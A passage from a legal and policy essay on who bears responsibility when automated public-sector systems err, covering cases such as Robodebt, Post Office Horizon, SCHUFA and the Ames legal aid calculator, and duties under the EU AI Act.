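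The barristers pointed out these errors, but the agency did not correct them. It also refused to disclose the calculator, saying that it had no obligation to and that the calculator contained confidential information. Nobody can appeal against a fee offer, so Ames applied for judicial review, in which a court examines whether a public body acted lawfully, rationally and fairly. The court does not normally decide whether the body reached the best result.

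Lord Justice Holroyde and Mr Justice Green found for Ames on two grounds. The offer was irrational because the agency had not corrected errors that the barristers had identified. Keeping the calculator secret was unfair and breached the agency's duty of transparency and clarity. Legal Futures' *Client wins JR over fees on offer to his barristers* (2018) reported Holroyde's view that the calculator "may be the sole determinant" of changes in the offer, so general assurances that the agency had considered the weight of the case were of little value. The judges rejected a third ground, illegality. They set aside the final offer and told the agency to decide again, rather than setting a fee themselves. They also ordered it to disclose the calculator, though it could redact confidential information.

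Ames sued the Lord Chancellor, the minister responsible for legal aid, so he did not have to find out who had mistaken files for pages. One case dealt with the inputs, the calculator and the refusal to explain it. This is a big practical advantage of holding the public body responsible. But Ames also had specialist barristers who knew how much material they had to read, and solicitors who brought the case for free. The parent who was refused legal aid over a missing allowance would probably have neither.

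### An unused tool and a faulty form

In the early 2000s, a university team built GetAid, a tool for Victoria Legal Aid in Australia, which was then spending a significant part of its budget on checking eligibility. One of the designers described it in Route Fifty's *Don’t fear robojustice. Algorithms could help more people access legal advice*. GetAid used decision trees and machine learning to advise on an applicant's finances and on whether the case had a reasonable chance in court. It could have shown applicants whether they qualified for legal aid, but it was never put online for them.

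The designers could build GetAid, but only Victoria Legal Aid could put it into public use. Doing so would have been a policy decision as well as a technical one, because a "reasonable chance" is a matter of judgement, and a body that lets software assess it chooses one interpretation for every applicant.

The court service in England and Wales put a faulty calculator online. Divorcing couples use Form E to disclose their finances, and the online version worked out their net assets automatically. For some people it failed to subtract certain debts and other liabilities, which made them look richer than they were. According to The Independent's *Divorce error on form caused by UK Government software glitch*, Nicola Matheson-Durrant of the Family Law Clinic in Ascot noticed the problem in a client's figures and told the Ministry of Justice.

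The ministry learned about the fault in December 2015 and corrected the form within four days, but the faulty version had been online since April 2014. *Family Justice* (2016), a statement to Parliament by justice minister Shailesh Vara, revealed that the same fault had also been present from April 2011 to January 2012. Court staff checked all 36,527 cases with a Form E from the two periods and found a wrong total in 3,638, or 10%.

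| Cases with a wrong total | Number | Who had to act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Still open | 1,403 | Court staff flagged the error to the court |
| Closed | 2,235 | The court service wrote to the parties, who could apply to change the order |

No judge or divorcing spouse could have carried out this search. But the ministry could not rewrite a judge's order, so in closed cases the parties had to apply for any change themselves. They could use a new form without paying a fee. Family Law's *New Forms D650 and D651 to tackle HMCTS errors* (2016) shows that they had to assert that the fault had "materially or significantly affected" the order. All 3,638 cases involved wrong forms, but Vara pointed out that many of the errors may have made no difference to the settlement, because the parties often dispute or update these figures later.

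Vara apologised for the fault. A month later, in a letter to a parliamentary committee, *HM Courts and Tribunals Service* (2016), the justice secretary, Gove, reported three more cases involving a related form. He also reported that court staff in Greater Manchester had processed 52 arrest warrants incorrectly by hand, and that managers had taken action against every employee they identified as responsible. He reported no such action over the faulty formulas, although Form E alone had produced about 70 times as many errors. It was evidently easier to blame someone who skipped a procedure than someone who wrote or approved a formula years earlier.

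### When software output counts as an official decision

A public body can be held responsible for a decision only if the law treats the decision as its own. For British benefits, section 2 of the *Social Security Act 1998* allows an officer, or "a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible", to make decisions that belong to the Secretary of State, the minister in charge. A computer's decision on a benefit claim is therefore legally the minister's. The section also covers contractors' computers where a contractor is allowed to make the decision. This resolves Sales's worry that a power to delegate to humans may not extend to machines, but only for the laws the section lists, which mostly concern benefits, pensions and child support and do not include legal aid.

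Section 2 makes an officer responsible for running the computer, which is different from checking each case. Counsel suggests that a fully automated process with little human oversight might breach the section, which presumes human responsibility. This seems doubtful for a fixed-rule calculator that someone maintains and tests properly, but more plausible for a system that learns from data and whose operators can't explain its results.

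*Reforming Benefits Decision-Making* (2021), a report by the law reform charity JUSTICE, notes that the Department for Work and Pensions says it automates processing steps but does not make automated decisions. The report found that automation was nonetheless causing significant errors in many cases. The minister has to answer for a decision whether the department automated all of it or only some of the steps, so the distinction hardly matters for responsibility.

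*Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a Federal Court of Australia case, was a dispute over about A$318,000. Joseph Pintarich owed the tax office about A$821,000 in tax and A$335,000 in interest, and his accountant asked it to cancel the interest. In December 2014 he received a letter in a deputy commissioner's name agreeing to accept A$839,115.43, a figure "inclusive of" estimated interest. He paid on time. The tax office later denied that it had cancelled the rest of the interest, and in 2016 it refused to cancel more than a very small part.

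The officer on the case had typed some information into a template for bulk letters. A computer system generated the letter, and the officer did not read it before it went out. He testified that he had made no decision about the interest, partly because he wrongly thought he lacked the authority. AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) explains that the trial judge found no sign of the deliberation that a decision required.

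All three appeal judges thought the letter naturally meant that the payment would settle the whole debt. But two of them held that the tax office had not decided to cancel the interest, because nobody had gone through a "mental process" of reaching that conclusion (quoted in Accountants Daily). In October 2018, Australia's highest court refused to hear a further appeal, according to *Automated ATO ‘decision’ letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails* (Campbell, 2018).

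Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that people can make decisions without explicit thought, and that a decision may differ from what its maker intended, which is why judges have a procedure for correcting slips in their own orders. Pintarich had no reason to doubt that the letter was the outcome of his request. Kerr also noted that the tax office could have argued that the letter was an invalid decision made by mistake, but had chosen not to.

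Kerr's view is more convincing as an account of responsibility. The tax office wrote the template, sent the letter and took the money. Under the majority's approach, the less attention an official gives a case, the easier it is for the body to disown the result. The ruling is narrow, since it concerned one letter that an officer had initiated, not a system designed to decide without people. Legislation can prevent a body from disowning automated decisions. Services Australia, the country's welfare agency, lists a provision of social security law that lets the department head arrange for computer programs to make decisions. The law treats those decisions as the department head's own.

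### Robodebt

Nobody doubted that the Australian government was responsible for the debts in Robodebt, the popular name for a scheme that ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover overpaid welfare benefits. The Department of Human Services compared the income people had reported each fortnight with yearly figures from the tax office. If the two did not match and the person did not supply payslips or other proof, the system spread the yearly figure evenly over the fortnights and calculated a debt from the average.

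In a simplified example with invented benefit rates, a woman is unemployed for 13 fortnights and receives A$500 in each. She then works for 13 fortnights at A$2,000 a fortnight and claims nothing. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 in a fortnight.

| | Actual income | Averaged income |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Income in each fortnight on benefit | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due | A$500 | A$50 |
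| Benefit paid | A$500 | A$500 |
| Apparent overpayment, per fortnight | A$0 | A$450 |
| Apparent debt over 13 fortnights | A$0 | A$5,850 |

The department demands A$5,850 from a woman who owes nothing. Averaging income is reliable only when it hardly changes, and people on unemployment benefit often have irregular work. The law required the department to use what they actually earned in each fortnight.

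Government lawyers had warned about this in 2014, before the scheme began. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled that averaging did not prove a debt and that the claimant did not have to disprove one. He made similar rulings later that year. The department did not appeal to the tribunal's higher level, which published its decisions. It accepted the rulings in those individual cases but kept using averaging on everyone else.

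Carney later argued in *The Automated Welfare State* (2023) that this kind of appeal, in which a tribunal considers a decision afresh, had failed because the government "gamed" it. By his figure, tribunals corrected only 0.05% of Robodebt errors. Carney was not a neutral observer, but the Royal Commission that investigated the scheme also criticised how the department had treated the tribunal's rulings.

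Court cases ended the scheme. Victoria Legal Aid, which had commissioned GetAid, sued on behalf of Deanna Amato, and in November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that her debt was unlawful. In 2021 Justice Murphy approved the settlement of a class action and found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. The government had to repay the roughly A$750 million it had collected, drop the remaining claims, and pay another A$112 million. In September 2025, after new evidence emerged at the Royal Commission, it agreed to pay a further A$475 million, subject to the court's approval.

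Murphy called Robodebt "a massive failure of public administration" that should have been obvious to senior public servants and the responsible ministers. In July 2023, the Royal Commission, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, made findings against individuals. It found that Scott Morrison, who had taken the proposal to cabinet as social services minister and later became prime minister, had allowed cabinet to be misled. Morrison rejected the finding. The commission also found that Kathryn Campbell, who had led the Department of Human Services, had done nothing of substance when she learned of doubts about the scheme's legality, and that Alan Tudge, a former human services minister, had abused his power by using information about claimants in the media to discourage criticism.

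The consequences for individuals have been much lighter than the criticism. In September 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission announced that 12 current and former officials, including Campbell, had broken the public service's code of conduct a total of 97 times. Those still in the service faced penalties such as fines and demotions, but the commission could not penalise those who had left. The National Anti-Corruption Commission at first declined to investigate six people the Royal Commission had referred to it. An inspector then criticised how its head had handled a conflict of interest, and in February 2025 the anti-corruption commission decided to investigate all six.

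Robodebt strongly supports holding the public body responsible, because a caseworker could not have stopped the scheme and the software did what the department wanted it to do. But when only the public body can see and repair an error, it can also choose not to repair it. The department was able to ignore legal advice, avoid appeals that might set a precedent, and keep sending out demands.

### The Dutch courts examine themselves

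Courts can also contribute to such failures. The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters or made them repay large amounts of childcare benefit, sometimes a whole year's worth because they had paid slightly less than their own share of the costs. It had used a risk-scoring system to choose which applications to check, and one factor was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. For years the courts accepted the authority's "all or nothing" reading of the law. The Council of State, which hears final appeals in such cases, abandoned that reading only in October 2019.

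After a parliamentary inquiry criticised the courts in December 2020, the Council of State and a group of district court judges each reviewed their own role in the affair. The district judges acknowledged that courts had kept following the Council's strict line even though they saw how harshly it affected parents. The Council concluded that it had kept to that line for too long.

Each of these rulings had a judge's name on it, but personal responsibility did not prevent the harm, because each judge could point to the court above. Only the institution could change the approach for everyone. The reviews were candid and unusual, but they fell short of accountability in Bovens's sense because the courts set the questions themselves and no outside forum could impose consequences on them.

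### Who pays, and who can make a public body answer

One objection is that public bodies do not pay for their mistakes with their own money. Taxpayers, including some of Robodebt's victims, will fund the A$475 million in compensation, and the officials and ministers who designed the scheme will pay none of it.

This is a weak argument against compensation. The victims need the money whether or not anyone deserves to suffer, and no official could pay such a sum. Taxpayers were also supposed to benefit from the savings, so it isn't obviously unfair for them to bear the losses. The objection is much stronger when applied to deterrence. Cabinet approved the scheme in 2015, and the second settlement came ten years later. A manager who expects to have changed jobs by then has little reason to worry about a settlement that the treasury will pay.

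Compensation therefore has to come with duties for particular people inside the body. Someone senior should have to sign a statement that a system is lawful and its results are accurate, and the body should keep that record after the person leaves. The body would still be responsible, but the people who approved a bad system would find it harder to avoid blame.

Judicial review can force a body to change course, as *Ames* and the Amato case show. But it is slow, and a government can sometimes avoid a ruling. Victoria Legal Aid's first Robodebt test case ended without one after the department reduced the client's debt to zero. In England, a claimant must normally apply promptly and within three months, which Sales thinks may be too little time to gather evidence about an opaque system. He also points out that the court has no formal process for examining many claims about the same algorithm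 together.

Sales suggests that judges themselves could extend the time limit, expect public bodies to explain their systems before a claim begins, and require a body to justify a system's results when there are signs of a wider problem. These changes would help someone like the parent in the legal aid example, who can't see the code. He is more cautious about remedies, and would give a public body time to repair an "expensive and generally effective AI system" rather than make the body scrap it. That is reasonable for a missing deduction in a form, but it would have been wrong for Robodebt, where the method itself was unlawful and each month of delay meant more false debts.

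Parliaments can act without waiting for a claimant. An Australian Senate committee recommended in 2017 that the government suspend Robodebt until it had fixed the scheme's unfair procedures, but the government kept it running for more than two years afterwards. British ministers reported the Form E errors to Parliament, but only after an outside lawyer had found the fault.

Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards (2025), in *The Inscrutable Code?*, argue that neither Parliament nor the courts examine automated government closely enough. They say the UK government has used at least 55 automated systems, many of them poorly understood. They propose compulsory impact assessments while a system is being designed or before a public body buys it. They would also make algorithm audits part of a public body's duty to be candid with the court in judicial review.

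An assessment before launch would probably have caught the Form E error, since anyone who tested the form with a few debts could have seen the total was wrong. It might have done little about Robodebt, because officials already had legal advice that averaging was unlawful and went ahead anyway. An assessment could stop a scheme like that only if the department sent it to an outside body, such as a parliamentary committee or the national auditor, with the power to ask why the scheme was continuing.

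## The case for holding designers and suppliers responsible

Unlike Robodebt's software, which did what the department wanted, the calculator in the invented legal aid case did not work as the board wanted, because the supplier had left out the child allowance. When the fault is in the product, the supplier is the obvious candidate for responsibility.

### Choices made before the first case

Suppliers make many choices that look technical but later decide cases. COMPAS, the tool in the *Loomis* case, ranks defendants from 1 to 10 against a comparison group. In the supplier's standard bands, 8 to 10 counts as high risk, and the judge sees only the label. If the supplier lowered the threshold to 7, roughly another tenth of the comparison group would be labelled high risk, even though they were no more dangerous than before.

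The supplier also has some influence over how good the human check can be, because it designs the screen. If the supplier in the legal aid example had listed the allowances next to the total, even a caseworker with only four minutes might have noticed that the child's allowance was missing.

Suppliers also tend to hear about defects first. A legal aid board knows about the complaints it receives, but a supplier with ten customers gets fault reports from all of them and can look at the code.

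Cost is another reason to hold suppliers responsible. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the cost of accidents should fall on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. Suppose a programmer needs 40 hours to check the legal aid software against the rules line by line. If caseworkers instead spent five minutes redoing the sum in each of the board's 50,000 files, they would need about 4,200 hours a year for as long as the board kept the software. If ten boards buy the product, the programmer's one check covers all of them. A supplier that has to pay for errors has a good reason to do that check.

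This argument is strongest for software that follows fixed rules. Nobody can find every future error by reading the code of a system that learns from data, but the supplier can still measure how often the system makes mistakes and whom they affect, and tell its customers.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. It applies when there is a decision, the decision is "based solely on automated processing", and it has legal effects on the person or affects them in a similarly significant way. The article does not mention AI, so it can cover a simple calculator as well as a learning system.

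Such decisions are lawful only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, a law with suitable safeguards authorises them, or the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person must be able to give their view, contest the result and get a human to intervene. Britain kept a version of Article 22 after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with looser rules that allow most such decisions with safeguards.

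In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected the assumption that a final human step is enough to avoid Article 22. Companies used to make that assumption, as Noguera (2024) explains in *Case C-634/21, OQ v. Land Hessen (C.J.E.U.)*. Courts and legal aid bodies also usually have a human at the end of the process, but that alone may not take them outside Article 22.

The case began when a lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private German credit agency. SCHUFA predicts whether people will repay by comparing them with others who have similar characteristics. OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to delete entries she thought were wrong. According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), SCHUFA gave her score as 85.96% and described its method in general terms.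 It refused to reveal which factors it used and how much each counted, calling this a trade secret, and added that lenders made the decisions. The data protection commissioner in the state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint. She went to court in Wiesbaden, where the judges asked the Court of Justice whether the score was itself an automated decision.

The Court held that SCHUFA's credit score was itself an automated decision, provided that the lender "draws strongly" on it. The Court read "decision" broadly enough to include a calculated probability, and SCHUFA plainly produced the score automatically. On the score's effect on OQ, the loan applicant, the Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.

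The judges also gave a practical reason, which is the most important one for suppliers. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic of the score, and the bank could not explain it because it generally doesn't have that information. OQ would have a right to an explanation but no way to get one. The Court treated the score as the decision, which placed the duty to explain on SCHUFA, the company that had the information. It left the judges in Wiesbaden to decide whether German law authorised the scoring.

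Lawyers disagree about how widely the ruling applies. Noguera expects it to affect health, insurance, housing and perhaps employment. Boardman and Lölfing, two lawyers at the firm Bird & Bird, think in *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings* that it is an overstatement to say the ruling has consequences for every provider of predictive AI, because it covers only scores on which the recipient relies heavily. They are right about that condition, but whether it is met depends on what users do in practice, so a supplier cannot avoid the ruling simply by calling its product advisory.

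### A risk score on a judge's desk

The Court of Justice did not discuss criminal courts, so we can only infer how its reasoning applies to them. Suppose a private firm collects a defendant's records, calculates a risk score and sends it to a judge who must decide whether to detain the defendant before trial. The score is produced automatically, and detention clearly has legal effects. Whether the Court's reasoning applies would then depend on whether the judge draws strongly on the score.

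If judges detained 97 of every 100 defendants with a high score, the pattern would closely resemble the banks' refusals. But the figure alone would not prove that judges relied on the score, because earlier convictions and missed hearings raise the score and are also reasons to detain someone without it. A researcher would need to know how often judges detain similar defendants when they have no score. The score changes little if judges detain 95 in 100 without it, but it probably decides many cases if they detain only 60.

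The Court's worry about explanations also applies to risk scores used in court. A judge cannot explain how the firm weighted a missed hearing, and the firm could claim, as SCHUFA did, that it had decided nothing. But unlike a bank employee, a judge also hears the defendant and has to give reasons. A judge who followed *Loomis* and did not let the score decide the outcome would probably not be drawing strongly on it.

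The inference is also uncertain in criminal cases, because a separate EU directive (2016/680) generally applies instead of the GDPR when police or courts process personal data. Article 11 of the directive has a similar ban on solely automated decisions. The Court could read that ban in the same way, but the SCHUFA judgment doesn't settle the matter.

The judgment offers a much better argument against firms that sell scores than against firms that sell software. SCHUFA held the data and calculated the scores itself. Data protection law places most duties on the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. If a supplier only licenses a program to a probation service and never handles the defendants' data, that organisation would usually be the probation service or the court.

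### How the EU AI Act divides the duties

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates suppliers more directly by imposing duties on anyone who sells a "high-risk" system. Its Annex III lists the uses that count as high-risk. Having a human reviewer does not take a system off the list because, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), human involvement cannot change what a system is for.

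Annex III's justice category covers AI that a judicial authority, or someone acting on its behalf, will use to help research and interpret facts and law, or to apply the law to a particular case. Suppliers can claim an exemption under Article 6(3) if the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves finished human work, detects departures from earlier decision patterns, or only prepares for an assessment. The European Commission's draft gives examples.

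| What the system does | Draft classification |
| --- | --- |
| Drafts a judgment from the facts and submissions | High-risk |
| Suggests precedents by analysing the facts of the case | High-risk |
| Searches case law by keyword | Outside the category |
| Transcribes a hearing | Outside the category |
| Sorts new claims into types, such as contract or inheritance | Exempt |
| Sorts claims and recommends whether they are admissible | High-risk |
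| Improves the style of a judgment the judge has written | Exempt |
| Estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending for a criminal court | High-risk, under the law enforcement category |

The last example can never be exempt, because the Act does not exempt systems that profile people, meaning systems that use personal data to evaluate someone's characteristics or likely behaviour. Under the draft, suppliers also could not avoid the rules by splitting a system into harmless-looking parts, because the parts would be assessed together if their joint output influences a decision.

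The exemption for preparatory tasks is harder to police. The draft would allow it for a tool that gives a caseworker general references to the law, but not for one that recommends a result. That distinction is reasonable, but in the public benefits category the draft also exempts a tool that summarises medical reports, on the ground that the caseworker must still review the relevant information in them. A caseworker who is short of time may read only the summary. The supplier, which would save money from the exemption, is also the first to judge whether it applies. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) notes that suppliers must still register these systems and document their assessment, which national authorities can ask to see.

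For high-risk systems, the Act divides duties between the supplier and the deploying body. Article 14 requires the supplier to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes understanding its limits, interpreting its output, and overriding or stopping it. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept software output without enough checking.

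Article 26 requires the deploying body to follow the supplier's instructions, monitor the system, and report serious problems to the supplier. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also tell people when it uses the system to make or help make decisions about them. Under Article 27, public bodies must assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use most high-risk systems. They must set out who could suffer harm, how humans will oversee the system, and what they will do if something goes wrong.

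If these duties applied to the legal aid case, a screen that showed only "850" and a refusal would be hard to defend under Article 14, since the caseworker could not interpret the figure. The board would have to answer for the four-minute limit under Article 26, because time is surely part of the support a reviewer needs. Holding each organisation responsible for what it controls is better than looking for a single culprit.

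But the duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them by 16 months, so the rules for Annex III systems now start on 2 December 2027. Systems already on sale by then fall under the rules only if their design changes significantly, although suppliers and users of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Suppliers can keep selling copies of an old model as long as its design stays the same, so a court that buys one may have to wait until 2030 for the Act's protection. It could wait longer, because the Act does not define "public authorities". For benefits, the European Commission's draft relies on case law about administrative bodies, and a supplier could argue that a court is not one.

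Enforcement may also vary between countries. Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, states in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* that national authorities will supervise AI used in the administration of justice, even where one company makes both the system and the general-purpose model behind it. Companies that breach the main duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but each country decides whether and how much to fine its own public bodies. The fines go to the state. The Act gives people harmed by a system a right to an explanation under Article 86, but few other rights they can use themselves and no right to compensation.

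### Does legal aid count as public assistance?

Annex III has another category for AI that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for "essential public assistance benefits and services". The European Commission's draft lists health care, social security benefits, and social services such as housing and childcare as examples, but not legal aid.

The list is only illustrative, and legal aid fits the draft's description of the category well. The draft covers benefits and services that people need to participate fully in society or improve their standard of living, and notes that applicants typically depend on them and are vulnerable. Someone who needs a lawyer to fight an eviction is in much the same position as someone applying for housing support. The draft excludes tax remission because it is not a benefit or service as such, but legal aid is a service.

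Annex III should probably be read to cover legal aid, but the Commission should state this in the final version of its draft. It would be strange to protect an applicant for childcare and not a parent who needs a lawyer in a custody case. However, the list of uses in Annex III is exhaustive even if the examples are not, and the draft takes its types of benefit mostly from EU texts on social protection. Lawmakers could also easily have named legal aid if they had wanted to include it.

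In some countries the justice category may apply instead. German courts decide on legal aid for civil litigation, so an AI tool that helped a judge assess an applicant's means or chances of success would be helping to apply the law to a particular case.

None of this would help the parent in the invented example, because the software was not AI. The Act's preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people. Some expert systems count as AI, and the European Parliament and Council gave expert systems their own code in a list of AI technologies. But an ordinary means-test calculator almost certainly does not count, and neither does the Form E spreadsheet or the software in Britain's worst computer-related miscarriage of justice.

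### Post Office Horizon

The Post Office began installing an accounting system called Horizon in its branches in 1999. ICL, a British computer firm owned by Japan's Fujitsu, built it, and Fujitsu later ran it. The subpostmasters who managed most branches were self-employed. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office demanded the money from them and prosecuted many for theft, fraud or false accounting. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases involving Horizon data, about 700 of them in prosecutions brought by the Post Office.

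Fujitsu knew more about Horizon's defects than anyone else. Its support staff kept a log of known errors, and some could change branch accounts remotely. In *Bates v Post Office* (2019), a civil case brought by 555 claimants, Mr Justice Fraser found that bugs could cause shortfalls in branch accounts, and that the first version of Horizon was "not remotely robust". He also criticised the evidence Fujitsu employees had given. A Fujitsu engineer testified for the prosecution in 2010 at the trial of Seema Misra, a subpostmaster who went to prison while pregnant. In 2013 a barrister advised the Post Office that the engineer had failed to tell courts about bugs he knew of. The engineer later told a public inquiry that he had not understood the duties of an expert witness.

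The Post Office, however, chose to prosecute people on evidence from Horizon, its faulty accounting program. It was also the supposed victim and the investigator, and it continued prosecuting after receiving warnings about the program. In *Hamilton v Post Office* (2021), the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions. It found that the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon's reliability properly or to disclose what it knew, and that the prosecutions were "an affront to the conscience of the court".

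The courts made the error harder to expose. Until 2000, anyone who relied on a computer record in an English criminal trial had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed this rule on the advice of the Law Commission, the official law reform body, which considered it burdensome and not very useful. Judges then applied an older presumption that a machine was working properly unless there was evidence otherwise.

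The presumption is reasonable for a simple device such as a speedometer, because faults are usually easy to notice. Horizon's faults, however, could affect one branch on one day and no others. The subpostmaster, who knew least about the software, had to rebut the presumption with evidence held in Fujitsu's logs and the Post Office's files. Misra's lawyers repeatedly asked for more data, but the trial went ahead without much of it.

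In 2024 Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute but did not abolish the presumption. Between January and April 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on possible changes, but the presumption was still in force at the end of that year. A fairer rule would make a prosecutor who relies on software disclose its known faults and show that it was reliable when it produced the record. That would also give public bodies a reason to demand error logs in their contracts with suppliers.

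The public has so far paid most of the bill. The government and the Post Office had paid more than £1 billion in compensation by the summer of 2025. Fujitsu's European head told MPs in January 2024 that the company had a moral obligation to contribute, but by the end of 2025 it had not committed to a sum. The law makes it difficult to turn such a moral obligation into a legal duty to pay.

### Where liability runs out

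ICL was sued over faulty public-sector software before Horizon. In 1990 St Albans council used an ICL program to count the residents who had to pay a local tax. A bug made the count almost 3,000 too high, so the council set the tax too low and lost money. ICL's contract limited its liability to £100,000. In *St Albans v ICL*, the High Court held that this limit was unreasonable under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, partly because ICL was a large company with £50 million of insurance. It awarded the council about £1.3 million. In 1996 the Court of Appeal agreed that the limit was unreasonable, but reduced the damages because the council had recovered some of its loss from residents in the year after the error.

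So a supplier cannot always rely on its contract to limit its liability. But only the council could bring this claim, because the residents who made up part of the shortfall had no contract with ICL. The parent refused legal aid would be in the same position. English courts also rarely let someone recover a purely financial loss in negligence from a company they have had no dealings with. The parent would have to pursue the legal aid board, which could then try to recover the money from the supplier if its contract allowed. A board that accepts a low limit on the supplier's liability in return for a cheaper product puts public money at risk, and has less reason to look for faults it would have to pay for itself.

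Article 25(4) of the AI Act requires the maker of a high-risk system and the firms that supply its components to agree in writing on the information and technical access the maker needs to comply with the Act. In 2026, the European Parliament and Council added fines for breaching this duty. These agreements should make it harder for a component supplier to withhold information about a known risk, but they do not give a person affected by the system's decision a claim against that supplier.

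In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI liability directive to help people who sue over harm caused by AI. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

The loss to people in court cases is smaller than it may seem. The proposal's preamble excluded harm that resulted from a human's assessment where the AI had only given information or advice. This would have ruled out most draft judgments and risk scores, since a judge makes the final decision. The reason given was that such cases were no harder to prove than cases without AI. That is difficult to believe when a defendant has to show how an undisclosed formula influenced a judge.

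The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software as a product. Injured people don't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, only that the product was defective and caused their damage, and courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. The manufacturer cannot use a contract to exclude its liability to injured people. It also cannot reduce that liability just because someone else, such as a judge who relied on the software, contributed to the harm.

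The directive covers only death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage, and the loss or corruption of data, so lost liberty is excluded. A man who spends three months in jail because of a faulty score could not claim for the jail time itself. If he developed a recognised psychiatric illness as a result, he might be able to claim for the illness and the earnings he lost because of it. An applicant refused legal aid has an even weaker case, because the loss is usually money or the help of a lawyer. According to the directive's preamble, neither purely economic loss nor discrimination triggers liability by itself.

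Data protection law offers another route. Article 82 of the GDPR lets people claim compensation for material or non-material damage from an organisation that breaks the regulation, so a firm in SCHUFA's position could owe damages for an unlawful score even if nobody was physically injured. The article does not help people claim against a supplier that never handles personal data.

### What a supplier can foresee

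Suppliers can fairly answer much of this by pointing out that they do not run courts or legal aid boards. A firm may sell a risk tool with careful instructions and later find that a court is entering arrests instead of convictions, or that judges have ten minutes for each hearing. Even the European Parliament and Council accept that bias can result from what users do with a system.

The SCHUFA judgment makes this problem worse, as Verfassungsblog points out. The same score may count as a decision if a bank follows it automatically, but not if the bank treats it as one factor among several. A credit agency has to inform people before it processes their data, and at that point it may not know how its customers will use the score. Boardman and Lölfing add that, in their experience, credit agencies typically tell lenders in their contracts not to base a decision solely on the score.

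Such a clause should not count for much if the supplier knows that its customers ignore it. Some misuse is also easy to predict, such as busy people following what is on the screen or officials entering wrong figures. Article 9 of the AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to plan for "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as well as for the intended use. A supplier that has watched caseworkers confirm every refusal in a trial should expect them to do the same after the launch.

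The Act shifts responsibility for unforeseeable uses to the user. Under Article 25, an organisation that changes the purpose of a system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the supplier's duties. If a court bought an AI tool to sort its post and then used it to predict reoffending, the court would have to meet the requirements for a risk assessment tool. The original supplier would generally have to cooperate and share technical information, unless it had clearly ruled out such a change.

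A duty to explain requires less foresight than a duty to compensate. Verfassungsblog notes that the US Fair Credit Reporting Act requires credit agencies to disclose scores to consumers and describe the main factors that lowered them, whatever the scores are later used for. Courts could demand the same of anyone who sells them a risk score. The supplier knows its own variables and weights when it sells the score, even if it doesn't know which judge will read the result.

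Compensation should depend more on where the fault arose. If a calculator goes out of date, as the Legal Aid Agency's did, the supplier should pay only if it had agreed to keep the calculator up to date. The legal aid software was already wrong when the supplier delivered it, so the supplier should pay for that error, but the board is still responsible for the time limit.

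## The argument that some outcomes leave no one fairly to blame

The cases against the judge, the public body and the supplier all assume that somebody could have prevented the error. Two arguments conclude that sometimes nobody can fairly be blamed. The problem of many hands comes from the way organisations divide work, and it would arise even in a legal aid office that used only paper. The responsibility gap comes from machines that learn. Writers on AI often treat the two as one argument because both conclude that no one is to blame, but they have different weaknesses.

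### Many small contributions

Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, gave the problem of many hands its name. He was writing about government officials, but the argument applies to any large organisation and goes roughly like this:

1. People deserve blame only for what they contributed to a harm, and only as far as they acted knowingly and freely.
2. In a large organisation many people each contribute a little, and most of them see only their own part of the work.
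3. So nobody deserves blame for the whole harm.

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computers. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, extends her argument to machine learning. Different teams may define the task, choose the data, select a model and monitor it in use. Any general-purpose model they start from was also built by many people. Bias can enter with the data and grow when a later team chooses between models. Nissenbaum and her colleagues still regard tracing such harms as a technical problem that people can solve.

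The premises show only that nobody is to blame for all of the harm. Several people may still be to blame for parts of it. Thompson himself defended personal responsibility in 1980, and in *Designing Responsibility* (2017) he rejects several excuses that would clear everyone of blame.

One excuse is that somebody else would have done the same thing. Suppose any of ten caseworkers would have confirmed a mistaken refusal of legal aid. Whoever handled the file could say that they made no difference, and if that excused them, nobody would be responsible for confirming it. Thompson instead asks whether the act would have been necessary if nobody else had been there to do it. Ignorance also does not excuse a senior official who could not have foreseen a particular mistake but should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely, for example because staff in a hurry skip checks. Officials who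 say they had no choice usually mean that they disliked all their options.

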